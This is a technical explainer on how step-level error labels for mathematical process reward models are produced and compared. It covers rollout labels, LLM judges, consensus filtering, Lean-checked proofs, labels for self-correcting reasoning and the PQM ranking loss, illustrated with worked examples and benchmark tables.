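Alibaba's Qwen team wanted first-error labels for millions of solutions, far more than people could read. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried sampling completions from every step and, separately, having a language model read the solution and point to the mistake. Neither method matched human labels at locating errors. Keeping only the solutions on which the two methods agreed worked better, and the team trained its released models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 72B, on those.

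### A first error from eight rollouts

The team collected about 500,000 problems with known answers and sampled six to eight solutions to each from its own math models. As in Math-Shepherd, it then ran eight rollouts from every step to get hard and soft labels. The hard label records whether any rollout reached the known answer, and the soft label is the fraction that did. The team trained PRMs on the hard labels with cross-entropy and on the soft labels with squared error, $(r-y)^2$.

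Unlike human first-error labels, rollout labels can go from 0 back to 1, because a later mistake can make the right answer reachable again. Zhang and colleagues removed every step after the first one labelled 0. They reasoned that the validity of later steps is irrelevant after an error, and that keeping those steps might confuse the model. The remaining data has the same form as OpenAI's, but much now depends on where the first 0 falls.

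### Errors placed too late or too early

Take the seven-step solution from the first section, where the sign error is in step 4. Suppose the rollouts go like this:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes out of 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Soft label | 1 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Hard label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Human label, later steps dropped | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – | – |

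One rollout from step 4 restores the missing minus sign. That is enough for a hard label of 1, so the first 0 comes three steps late. The PRM then learns to accept both the sign error and the bad factorisation in step 6.

The opposite mistake, a false 0 on a correct step, happens when the completing model is too weak for the problem. Suppose it succeeds 20% of the time from any correct prefix. The chance that all eight rollouts fail is $0.8^8$, or about 17% per step. For a solution with five correct steps, the probability of at least one false 0 is about 60%. If the false 0 falls on step 2 of the example, the removal rule discards step 4, which contains the real error, and leaves the false 0 as the only negative label.

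In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured both mistakes by running eight rollouts per step on ProcessBench's human-labelled solutions. They compared the results with how often each completing model could solve the problem from scratch. Errors placed too early were concentrated on problems the model rarely solved. For the stronger Qwen model, errors placed too late were concentrated on problems it usually solved, because it could correct mistakes in the solutions it was given. On these problems, the rollouts usually placed the error close to its true position, and large misses were rarer than small ones.

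A stronger completing model therefore removes some mistakes and adds others. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard rollout labels with the human labels in PRM800K's test set. The rollout labels matched the human labels for 61% of steps when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or its 14B version wrote the completions, and for 63% when the 32B version did.

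### Human, judge and rollout labels compared

For the second method, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct check each solution paragraph by paragraph. The prompt told this judge to stop at the first error, since later paragraphs might depend on it, so its labels have the same form as the others. The team then trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on labels from each source:

| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
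|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Judging model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Rollouts, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |

(The PRM800K figure exceeds that dataset's 75,000 solutions, presumably because each rated alternative to a step makes a separate sample.)

The judge and Qwen's rollouts labelled the same 860,000 solutions, so the 6.4-point F1 gap between the PRMs trained on them comes from the labels. Differences from the PRM trained on human labels are harder to attribute to the labels, because the solutions differ too. Still, that PRM did best on the Olympiad-level parts of ProcessBench, even though its human-labelled training set, PRM800K, covers only MATH problems.

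The PRMs fail in different ways that the average F1 doesn't show. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, the PRM trained on Qwen's rollouts accepted only 54.4% of the fully correct solutions, as we would expect if many of its training labels had placed errors too early. It located only 12.1% of the real errors. The judge-trained PRM accepted 95.4% of the correct solutions and located 22.3% of the errors, so it rarely rejected a correct solution but was too lenient. On grade-school problems, where a competent model seldom fails from a correct step, the PRM trained on Qwen's rollouts had the highest F1, 74.0, compared with 68.2 for the one trained on human labels.

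Best-of-8 almost reverses the ranking. Human labels come last among the three main sources, ahead of only Math-Shepherd's data. This is limited evidence, because the scores are close and none of the four PRMs beat a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Qwen's rollouts beat the human labels by an average of 1 point across seven benchmarks, and more than two thirds of that gap comes from Minerva Math.

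Zhang and colleagues trace the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps. A PRM should give these solutions low scores, but best-of-8 penalises it if it then picks a solution with a wrong answer. Several publicly available PRMs seem to avoid this penalty by mostly scoring the final answer, since they give their lowest score to the final step in over 40% of solutions. F1 is therefore the more relevant of the two tests for judging first-error labels.

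### Keeping solutions where both methods agree

Consensus filtering keeps a solution only if the rollouts and the judge place the first error at the same step, or both find no error. In the worked example, the rollouts place the first error at step 7. A judge that spots the sign error places it at step 4, so the filter discards the solution without checking which location is correct.

About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed the filter. A PRM trained on them did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Best-of-8 results hardly changed. At this scale, the filter made training more efficient but didn't produce a better PRM than the judge's labels alone.

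The released PRMs did much better. The filter kept 1.5 million of 3 million solutions, and the 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on them reached an F1 of 73.5. The judge, which is ten times larger, scores 61.2 when prompted to find errors. The PRM also beat the majority vote in best-of-8, by 67.6% to 66.2%. Neither dataset size nor filtering alone seems to explain the improvement. An early PRM trained on the team's large rollout dataset without filtering scored 40.2, and filtering the smaller set gave an F1 of about 46. The released PRMs' training data also included solutions from newer models, which may have contributed.

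The filter probably works because the two methods tend to make different mistakes. A label that misplaces the error passes the filter only if both methods choose the same wrong step. They can more easily both miss an error altogether, for instance in a solution that reaches the right answer despite a bad step, where most rollouts succeed and the judge is lenient. Many of the remaining wrong labels are therefore likely to be in solutions marked as fully correct.

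The released 7-billion-parameter PRM still learned to find such errors. On the ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, it located the error 53.9% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the PRM trained on PRM800K and 3.8% for the one trained on Math-Shepherd's data.

Agreement is weaker evidence when the sources tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten model judges, in a study that was not about process rewards. Rollouts and a judge work in different ways, which should make shared mistakes less likely, but here both came from Qwen models.

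### Hard labels, soft labels and the threshold

Before filtering, hard and soft labels gave similar results, with both leading to an F1 of 40.2 in the first experiments. After filtering, hard labels did substantially better on ProcessBench and in best-of-8. Zhang and colleagues think noise in the unfiltered data had hidden the difference.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* gives two reasons for preferring hard labels. First, whether a step is correct shouldn't depend on what happens later, yet many correct steps get soft labels below 1, which makes them harder to distinguish from incorrect ones. Second, eight rollouts give a noisy estimate. If the true success rate is 0.5, the standard deviation of the soft label is about 0.18.

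The worked example suggests why filtering matters so much. Its soft labels fall from 0.875 to 0.125 at the sign error, while its hard labels stay at 1, so the soft labels are more informative for this solution. But the filter removes solutions like this one. In the solutions that remain, the hard labels usually put the first error in the right place, and the main effect of soft labels is to give lower scores to correct steps on difficult problems.

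Requiring more than one success before calling a step correct might reduce the late errors, but it made results worse overall. When Zhang and colleagues tested higher thresholds on the 3 million unfiltered solutions, results on both tests declined as the threshold rose. By the earlier arithmetic, requiring two successes out of eight instead of one raises the chance of a false 0 from 17% to 50% for a correct step with a 20% success rate. Each false 0 also removes the rest of the solution, so it makes sense that requiring only one success worked best.

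A step with one lucky success still isn't necessarily a good positive example. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied PRMs for problems with images in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, using a dataset with 16 rollouts per step. They compared two subsets of equal size, in which 11% and 13% of steps had negative labels. The first favoured solutions with both good and bad steps. The second consisted of the solutions with the lowest average success rates, so many of its positive labels rested on a few lucky rollouts. The first subset produced the better PRM. This is consistent with the Qwen result if it is best to leave out solutions with doubtful steps, because relabelling those steps as wrong creates too many false errors.

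Ding and colleagues found a compromise that needs no judge. They use soft labels only for the last two steps before the first 0, where missed errors are most likely, and hard labels for earlier steps. They also divide each soft label by the model's success rate on the whole problem, capping the result at 1. If the model succeeds 20% of the time both from the start and from a given step, that step gets a 1. This addresses the objection that soft labels give low scores to correct steps on hard problems. In the worked example, steps 5 and 6 would get soft labels, but step 4, which contains the sign error, is one step too early and would keep its 1. Trained on 197,000 samples, their PRM had an F1 of 59.1, slightly above the 56.5 from PRM800K.

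### Discounting rollouts that repair the step

Xie and colleagues tackle late errors more directly by using a language model to check whether a later step in each successful rollout explicitly corrects the step being labelled. If it does, the rollout counts as a failure for the labelled step. The rollout that restored the minus sign would no longer count in favour of step 4, which would get a 0.

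The check has a blind spot, though. A rollout from step 6 that tests both roots and reports only 5 never revises the bad factorisation, so it still counts as a success. The check also does nothing about correct steps from which every rollout fails. (Solutions that contain their own corrections raise a separate labelling problem, which a later section covers.)

Xie and colleagues use the PRM itself to correct these remaining mistakes. They train it on the corrected labels, score every step in the training data, replace a label $y$ with the model's score $r$ wherever $|r-y|$ exceeds a threshold, and retrain. The threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1 over three rounds, so the model's scores gradually replace more labels.

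With the same 128,000 solutions throughout, F1 was 30.4 for ordinary rollout labels, 44.3 after the check for corrections, and 57.4 after the three rounds. In one example, a step correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23. The PRM trained on ordinary rollout labels gave this step 40 out of 100, and the final PRM gave it 89. In another, a step treats 481 as prime, although it is $13 \times 37$. Its score fell from 89 to 43 after the check and to 36 after the retraining.

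Letting a model overrule its training labels is risky because it may overrule correct ones. Xie and colleagues argue that few wrong labels remain after the check, so when the model strongly disagrees with a label, the label is more likely to be wrong than the prediction. Their measurements only partly support this. With the models they used to build the training set, the check raised agreement with human labels from 66.5% to 69.3% of steps, which leaves many wrong labels. The gain in F1 is better evidence that the method works. It may work because rollout mistakes are somewhat random; if so, a model trained on many similar steps could average them out. If the labels were consistently wrong, retraining would be more likely to reinforce the mistake.

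### LeanPRM and the first unjustified step

Rollouts require a final answer to check, which a proof doesn't have. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) instead locates errors in proofs with Lean, a program that checks mathematics written in a formal language. A language model writes each step of a proof both in ordinary prose and in Lean's language, without seeing whether the formal version passes. The first step that Lean rejects is labeled as the first error, and every later step also gets a negative label, as in DeepMind's study. A second model reads Lean's error message and tries to discard proofs that failed only because of the formal wording. The dataset has 10,634 proofs, of which 4,264 contain an error.

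LeanPRM marks the first step that the proof fails to justify, even if the step is true. This is stricter than the rule Zheng and colleagues used for ProcessBench, which counted a missing justification as an error only if it affected the solution's validity. In one proof about 1,985 numbers, each number has one of 512 patterns, and step 5 claims that any $n$ of them contain at least $(n-512)/2$ separate pairs with matching patterns. The claim is true, because whenever more than 512 numbers remain unpaired, two of them must match. But Lean rejected the formal version, so LeanPRM labels step 5 as the first error. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose step 6, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 found no error.

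Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write out its reasoning and then label every step. For a flawed proof, the main part of its reward is the share of correct steps it labels correct, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it labels incorrect. If the worked example were one of the proofs, a model that rejected everything from step 3 on would get $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 = 0.67$, and one that rejected everything from step 5 on would get $1 \times \tfrac{3}{4} = 0.75$. Both answers narrowly miss the first error and would count as failures on ProcessBench, but here they get partial credit because the later steps have labels.

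With the same training procedure, LeanPRM's labels led to better results than PRM800K's on four of five benchmarks, by 4 to 14 points. On the fifth, ProcessBench, training on LeanPRM raised the model's F1 only from 74.3 to 74.9, while the model trained on PRM800K reached 83.0. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of this gap comes from the difference in labeling rules, since a model that learns to reject true but unjustified steps will often flag an error before the position that ProcessBench counts as correct. In a longer training run, the number of these early flags rose from 158 to 236 and then 379.

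The researchers haven't tested this explanation directly, and wrong labels could produce the same pattern. Claude Opus 5 reviewed a sample of the steps marked as errors and, in each of the two largest classes of mathematical error, judged 13 of 30 sound and justified. The researchers believe most of these were correct steps whose Lean version had failed for formal reasons. A model trained on such labels would also learn to flag errors too early, so someone would have to read the early flags to find out how many come from the stricter rule.

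## Labels for reasoning that corrects itself

Dropping and penalising both treat the text after a first error as having little to teach. That suits a solution that simply carries on from its mistake, but reasoning models, which think at length before answering, often notice a mistake and go back. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, argue that PRMs for such solutions need labels on the later steps, because some of those steps are good. (This is a different team from the Yang and colleagues who studied irrelevant context.)

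They first tested existing PRMs on two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. Every step was correct in one set, while the solutions in the other contained wrong steps that the model later corrected. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 98% of the first set and 88% of the second. The acceptance rate fell from 79% to 27% for Math-Shepherd's released PRM and from 93% to 59% for Skywork-PRM-7B, another open model. These drops matter if the goal is to find right answers. But a PRM that rejects a solution because of a low score on a wrong step has found a real error, and the fault lies in the method used to turn step scores into a verdict.

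### Error propagation and error cessation

Yang and colleagues add two rules for steps that follow an error:

- **Error propagation:** a step is incorrect if it builds on the earlier mistake without correcting it or starting a new approach.
- **Error cessation:** a step is correct if it corrects the mistake or starts a new approach that is free of errors.

Suppose a coat costs 80 dollars, and a shop takes 25% off and then adds 10% tax. A model works out the final price like this:

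| Step | Content | Dropping | Penalising | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A quarter of 80 is 20. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | The reduced price is 80 − 20 = 50. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | The tax on 50 is 5. | – | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Wait, 80 − 20 is 60, not 50. | – | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | The tax on 60 is 6. | – | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | The final price is 66. | – | 0 | 1 |

Penalising the steps after the first error trains the PRM to score the correction in step 4 as low as the mistake in step 2. Dropping those steps gives it no training on corrections. Under the new rules, step 4 gets a 1. A step that ignored the earlier work and computed 80 × 0.75 × 1.1 = 66 would also get a 1, because that is a sound new approach.

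A step that rechecks earlier work doesn't get a label of 1 if it leaves the error in place. In an 11-step solution that Yang and colleagues print, step 5 divides 4 by 2.5 and gets 0.625. Steps 7 and 8 both begin with "Wait" and recheck the work, but they keep the same wrong figure, so both are labeled 0. Step 9 gets the correct value, 1.6, and steps 9 through 11 are all labeled 1.

### When the right equation returns by accident

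The rules are harder to apply to the seven-step solution with the sign error. Step 4 contains the error and step 5 builds on it, so both get a 0. Step 6 reaches the right equation, $(x-5)(x-1)=0$, through a bad factorisation. A judge who compares the solution with a correct derivation could reasonably conclude that the error has ceased, although the missing minus sign goes unnoticed in step 6.

Step 6 gets a 0 under the prompt that Yang and colleagues wrote for their judging model. The judge has to look for a new error in the step before applying either rule, and the bad factorisation is a new error.

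The difficulty comes back if the solver then substitutes both roots into the original equation, rejects 1 and keeps 5. This check proves that 5 is a solution, but the problem asks for all solutions, and the claim that there are no others still depends on the faulty algebra. The step is therefore partly a fresh argument and partly error propagation. If it is also the last step, a separate instruction in the prompt gives it a 1 when its answer matches the known one. The labels would then be 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, although nothing in the solution corrected the mistake.

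The correction may also not be an accident. Li and Li print a second solution to this problem by the same model, which also reaches $x^2-10x+5=0$ and factorises it as $(x-5)(x-1)$. Perhaps the model favours factorisations with whole-number roots, or has seen the problem before. Either way, the written steps don't show why the model arrived at the right equation, so someone who reads only those steps can't tell whether it recovered from its error or made a lucky slip.

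### An o1 judge and 1.7 million samples

To generate solutions that contain corrections, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 2,000 long solutions that a language model had re-divided into coherent steps. They used this model to solve problems from the MATH training set and from the 1983 to 2023 editions of AIME, an American high-school competition. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, then read each solution alongside the known answer and labeled every step 0 or 1, with a short explanation. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM with cross-entropy loss on the resulting 1.7 million samples (apparently steps, not solutions).

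The choice of judge mattered. Human checkers accepted 96.3% of o1's step judgements, compared with 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% for GPT-4o. The checkers saw each model's verdict and explanation before deciding, which may have made them too lenient, but they did so for all three models.

In best-of-64 selection among the generator's solutions, the new PRM chose a correct solution for 81.6% of MATH500 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, whose training data stops at the first error, did so for 77.6%. PRMs that Yang and colleagues trained on PRM800K and on Math-Shepherd's data reached 71.2% and 75.8%, respectively. The new PRM got 8 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems right, the same as Math-Shepherd's released PRM and more than the others.

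It also did well on solutions from a different model, a small one distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For each AIME problem, the PRM had to choose among ten solutions, of which at most two were correct. It picked a correct one on 16 of 30 problems, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B did so on 11. Its lead over other PRMs was largest on the benchmarks whose solutions contained the most reflection, though those benchmarks also had the hardest problems and the longest solutions.

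Yang and colleagues also report that their PRM has the best ordinary F1 (not ProcessBench F1) for classifying individual steps, 0.828 against 0.768 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. This is weaker evidence of quality than the best-of-64 results, because o1 helped label the test set and the other PRMs had learned from labels with a different meaning.

### Separating the labels from the labeller

The older PRMs learned from different solutions as well as different labels, so their lower scores can't show how much the two rules helped. A better test keeps the solutions and o1's labels but deletes every label after the first error. Since this leaves fewer labels, Yang and colleagues also trained a third PRM with extra solutions to bring the number of labels back up.

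| Training labels from o1 | MATH500, best-of-8 | MATH500, best-of-64 | AIME 2024, best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | 78.6% | 79.2% | 7 of 30 |
| Up to the first error | 76.4% | 78.0% | 6 of 30 |
| Up to the first error, extra solutions | 77.0% | 79.2% | 5 of 30 |

The later labels and the extra solutions each added about 1.2 points on MATH500, averaged over four values of N. On AIME, the PRM trained on all steps stayed ahead, but only by one or two problems. So the later labels provide more training signal per solution, but there is little evidence that they improve the PRM in ways that a larger set of first-error labels couldn't.

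Changing the labeller made a bigger difference. The team relabelled the same solutions, which had close to a million steps, using hard labels from eight rollouts per step instead of o1's labels. The PRM trained on o1's labels did better by 1.8 to 3.4 points on MATH500, and by 7.8 to 9.4 points when the solutions to choose from came from a Llama model. Part of the reason may be that a rollout can correct a wrong step and still reach the right answer. The rollout labels were also unreliable. When two models completed the same prefixes, their hard labels agreed on only 79% of steps, and agreement fell as solutions got longer.

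Even the 1.2-point gain may come from outcome labels on last steps, and not from what the two rules teach the PRM about corrections. Yang and colleagues score a whole solution by its last step, and under the prompt, that step's label depends on whether the final answer is right. Training on all steps therefore teaches the PRM to act as an ORM on the step whose score best-of-N uses. Deleting everything after the first error removes this outcome label from every solution with an error before the last step, so the remaining last-step labels are mostly positive. A PRM trained on first-error labels plus the last step's label would distinguish the two explanations, but the study doesn't include one.

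The study also doesn't include a PRM trained on o1's labels with every later step penalised. The argument against penalising is a good one for solutions like the coat example, where penalising gives a true and useful correction a 0, but the study doesn't measure how much harm this does.

The small gain would make sense if real corrections are uncommon. For *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had people annotate 1,236 long solutions from early reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. About 67.8% of the reflections didn't help reach the right answer, though the share may be lower in general because the researchers had selected solutions that were likely to contain errors. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that what reasoning models write after their first candidate answer mostly confirms it. That finding doesn't cover corrections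 made before any answer appears, like the one in the coat example. Still, if most reflection changes nothing, labels for successful corrections will make up only a small part of the training data.

### Whether later steps have a well-defined label

Zheng et al. and Gadetsky et al. hold the opposing view that correctness becomes ambiguous after the first error. Jia et al. went further in 2026 and called the correctness of individual later steps "ill-defined" because those steps inherit the mistake.

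This is a fair description of step 5 in the worked example, but it doesn't fit the coat example. There, step 4 replaces 50 with 60, so steps 5 and 6 don't rely on anything false.

Jia and colleagues accept this point in an appendix, where they sketch an extension of their method. They represent a solution as a graph that links each conclusion to the ones it was derived from. Retracting a conclusion removes it from the graph, and a step's label depends on whether the remaining graph contains an error. In the coat example, step 4 removes the false price of 50, along with the tax of 5 that depended on it. The labels are 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, the same as under the rules of Yang and colleagues. The extension is untested and needs a reliable way to turn text into a graph, but it leaves little disagreement about how to label explicit corrections.

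The objection is stronger when the text doesn't make clear what happened to the error. In the PRM800K solution about 20! and 200,000, the eleven steps after the mistake neither use it nor correct it. Yang and colleagues' definition of error propagation doesn't cover these steps, because it includes only steps that build on the mistake. Their prompt is stricter and assigns 0 to any step that offers neither a correction nor a new idea. *AudioProcessBench* would count the steps as correct. It also accepts a step that only restates the reasoning so far, provided the step doesn't strengthen a wrong conclusion.

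A step containing only "that looks wrong" is similarly hard to label. It may be true and may lead to the correction, but under a literal reading of the prompt it gets a 0 because it fixes nothing. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains models to write three distinct types of step: ordinary solution steps, error-detection steps and fixed steps, which replace the faulty reasoning. With solutions in this form, a labeller could check whether an error-detection step had identified a real error, and judge the repair separately.

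So later steps can have well-defined labels only under a given rule, and researchers have chosen different rules. People can apply a rule consistently if it is strict enough. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts labelled all 1,860 steps of 200 solutions, mostly to open-ended competition problems, and counted any step derived from an earlier mistake as incorrect. The work took more than 500 hours and included three rounds of review, which may explain why few datasets are labelled this way.

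First-error labels can be ambiguous too. In a small pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43.4% on the exact step where it first went wrong. Allowing a difference of one step raised this to 64.3%. Ambiguity alone is therefore a weak reason to keep first-error labels and reject all later ones. It better justifies leaving out only the steps whose status is unclear, such as the factorisation of 20!, and keeping the labels on explicit corrections.

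### Recovery and the score of the whole solution

Combining the step scores into one number can still lose the benefit of good labels for corrections. Suppose a PRM gives the six steps of the coat solution 0.95, 0.10, 0.10, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95. A competing solution has a wrong answer, and the PRM gives each of its six steps an uncertain 0.60.

| Solution score | Coat solution | Coat solution without steps 2 and 3 | Wrong solution |
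|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Product | 0.008 | 0.77 | 0.047 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Ranking by either the minimum or the product puts the wrong solution first, even though the PRM scored the coat solution sensibly. No later step can raise either score. A PRM that failed to detect the mistake in step 2 would give the coat solution a better score than one that detected it.

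Using only the last step's score avoids the problem, which is presumably why it suits the labels of Yang and colleagues, but the result then depends on a single score. The alternative is to remove retracted steps before combining the scores, as the graph of Jia and colleagues would allow. This is easy in the coat example, where step 4 identifies the figure it replaces, but harder when a model starts a new approach without indicating whether it has abandoned the old one.

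## Li and Li's ranking loss compared with classification

Cross-entropy loss compares each step's score with that step's own target, not with the scores of other steps. Li and Li argue that this wastes information, because a first-error label also implies that the steps before the error should rank above the error and everything after it. Their Process Q-value Model (PQM) learns from this ranking and needs no extra annotation, since the position of the first error already separates correct steps from wrong ones.

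### A score in log-odds

Li and Li want the score to measure reachability. Suppose an ideal solver takes over after step $t$, and let $p_t$ be the probability that it reaches the correct final answer. The Q-value of the step is the log-odds of that success:

$$Q_t = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

A probability of 0.5 gives a Q-value of 0, 0.9 gives about 2.2, and 0.01 gives about −4.6. These Q-values are log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit, so they suit a loss based on differences between scores.

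Li and Li work out how the Q-values in a solution should be ordered and train PQM to reproduce that order, without measuring $p_t$.

### Why the scores should rise, drop and keep falling

The derivation assumes that the ideal solver's next step after a correct prefix is much more likely to be correct than wrong. It also assumes that the solver is more likely to reach the right answer from a correct prefix than from a wrong one.

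Take two steps $n$ and $m$, with $n$ earlier. Let $S^+$ be the chance of success if the prefix up to step $m$ is correct, and $S^-$ the chance if it is wrong. By the second assumption, $S^+ > S^-$. If the prefix up to step $n$ is correct, let $c$ be the probability that the solver is still on a correct prefix at step $m$. The chance of success at step $n$ is then an average over the two possibilities:

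$$p_n = c\,S^+ + (1-c)\,S^-, \qquad\text{so}\qquad S^+ - p_n = (1-c)(S^+ - S^-) > 0.$$

The later correct step therefore has the higher value. Each correct step removes one opportunity to go wrong.

The argument for wrong steps is a mirror image. If the prefix up to step $n$ is wrong, let $w$ be the probability that the solver has got back to a correct one by step $m$. Then

$$p_n = w\,S^+ + (1-w)\,S^-, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_n - S^- = w(S^+ - S^-) > 0.$$

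A second wrong step has a lower value than the first because the solver has used up a chance to recover.

The size of the drop at the first error depends partly on how likely the solver was to get that step right. Suppose the solver's next step is correct with probability 0.9, and that it goes on to succeed 80% of the time after a correct step and 10% of the time after a wrong one. Its chance of success before the step is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.73$. A correct step raises this by 0.07 and a wrong one lowers it by 0.63, which is nine times as much because the solver was nine times as likely to get the step right as to get it wrong.

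Write $Q_0$ for the value before the first step. For the seven-step solution with the sign error in step 4, the predicted order is

$$Q_7 < Q_6 < Q_5 < Q_4 \ll Q_0 < Q_1 < Q_2 < Q_3.$$

When Li and Li had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct complete partial solutions, its success rates generally rose over correct steps and fell over wrong ones.

The proof treats all correct prefixes of a given length as interchangeable, so its result holds only on average. A particular correct step can still lower the chance of success. For example, it can commit the solver to a harder route or, like the squaring in step 2, create a false root that the solver may forget to reject.

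Step 6 is a clearer exception because it accidentally restores the right equation. Under Li and Li's definition, $Q_6$ should be higher than $Q_5$, but the predicted order puts it lower because both steps count as wrong under the first-error label.

### When classification is the limiting case

If the solver is perfectly consistent, its next step is always correct after a correct prefix, and it never recovers from a wrong prefix. Then $c = 1$ and $w = 0$, and both differences derived above disappear. Every correct step has a success probability of 1, and every wrong step has a success probability of 0.

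These are the targets cross-entropy uses when a designer penalises later steps. Li and Li therefore describe classification as a special case of their framework. The targets are accurate only when a correct prefix guarantees success and a wrong one guarantees failure. Real solvers are less predictable, so the true success probabilities lie between the two targets.

Cross-entropy is still suitable if the score is meant to represent prefix correctness, because 0 and 1 are then the right targets however reliable the solver is. Li and Li also say that classification treats the steps independently. This is true of the loss but not of the model, which reads all the earlier steps before scoring the next one.

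### The loss and its margin

PQM's loss adapts the Plackett–Luce model, which describes a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining item. Let $C$ be the set of correct steps, numbered from 1, and $W$ the set of wrong ones. Each correct step $t$ contributes the term

$$-\log\frac{e^{Q_t}}{\sum_{q=0}^{t} e^{Q_q} + \sum_{w\in W} e^{Q_w+\zeta}}.$$

The sum also includes a term for the starting point, whose score $Q_0$ Li and Li fix at 0, and the total is divided by the number of correct steps. A term is small when step $t$ scores well above everything else in the denominator, namely the starting point, the earlier correct steps and all the wrong steps. The margin $\zeta$ is added to each wrong step's score, so a correct step's score must exceed those of the wrong steps by a wide gap to make the term small.

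The loss does not order the wrong steps relative to each other, although the theorem does. Li and Li left out this ordering because in their training data every step after the first error is labeled wrong without being checked.

For the worked example, they printed PQM's scores next to the cross-entropy scores given earlier:

| Step | Cross-entropy PRM | PQM, log-odds | PQM, as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
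| 1 | 0.916 | −0.308 | 0.424 |
| 2 | 0.882 | −0.053 | 0.487 |
| 3 | 0.848 | −0.070 | 0.482 |
| 4 | 0.628 | −5.445 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.584 | −5.493 | 0.004 |
| 6 | 0.489 | −6.164 | 0.002 |
| 7 | 0.399 | −6.811 | 0.001 |

Consider the term for step 3 with a margin of 4. With PQM's scores, the numerator is $e^{-0.070} = 0.932$. The starting point and the three correct steps add $1 + 0.735 + 0.948 + 0.932 = 3.616$ to the denominator. The wrong steps, after the margin has raised their scores, add $0.236 + 0.225 + 0.115 + 0.060 = 0.635$. The term is

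$$-\log\frac{0.932}{3.616+0.635} \approx 1.52.$$

The loss would be 1.36 without the wrong steps, so they account for only 0.16 of it. The rest comes from comparing step 3 with the starting point and with steps 1 and 2. Without the margin, the wrong steps would add 0.003 to the loss, and training would barely lower their scores further.

The cross-entropy PRM's scores must first be converted to log-odds, which gives 1.72 for step 3 and 0.52 for step 4. This is a drop of 1.2, compared with 5.4 for PQM. The same term is now 3.92, of which the wrong steps contribute 2.43. This isn't a fair test of the cross-entropy model, which wasn't trained on this loss, but it shows that the ranking loss would correct a drop at the error that is much smaller than the margin requires.

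PQM gives all three correct steps probabilities below 0.5, so the usual threshold of 0.5 would place the first error at step 1. The cross-entropy PRM first falls below 0.5 at step 6, so neither model locates the sign error with that threshold. A threshold of 0.1 would work for PQM, while the cross-entropy PRM would need one between 0.628 and 0.848.

The low scores on correct steps make sense given how PQM is trained. Fixing $Q_0$ at 0 treats every problem as one the solver gets right half the time, so the scores are relative to a starting point set by convention. Although PQM's outputs are called Q-values, nothing in the training makes them match real success rates. Step 6 is further evidence of this, since its score falls just where the right answer becomes reachable again.

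### Results on MATH500

To compare the losses, Li and Li trained models on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels, with every step after the first error marked wrong. All the models started from the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Each one then chose among 128 solutions per problem, using the lowest step score as the score of the solution. The solutions came from three generators:

| Percentage correct on MATH500 | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
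|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 24.4 | 18.4 | 37.4 |
| ORM | 38.2 | 28.2 | 43.2 |
| Cross-entropy PRM | 42.0 | 37.0 | 39.8 |
| PQM, margin 2 | 41.2 | 35.0 | 51.4 |
| PQM, margin 4 | 44.6 | 39.0 | 47.8 |

The paper's headline result, a gain from 39.8% to 51.4% on Llama's solutions, is the most favourable comparison in the table. The margin that produced this gain did slightly worse than cross-entropy on solutions from the other two generators. With a margin of 4, PQM beat cross-entropy on all three generators' solutions, by 2.6, 2.0 and 8.0 points. Each percentage is based on 500 problems and has a standard error of about 2 points, so only the gains on Llama's solutions are clearly larger than the noise.

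Part of PQM's lead on Llama's solutions also comes from the cross-entropy PRM becoming less accurate when it had more solutions to choose from. Its accuracy fell from 43.6% with 8 solutions to 39.8% with 128, where even the ORM was more accurate. With 8 solutions, PQM led by about 4 points at either margin.

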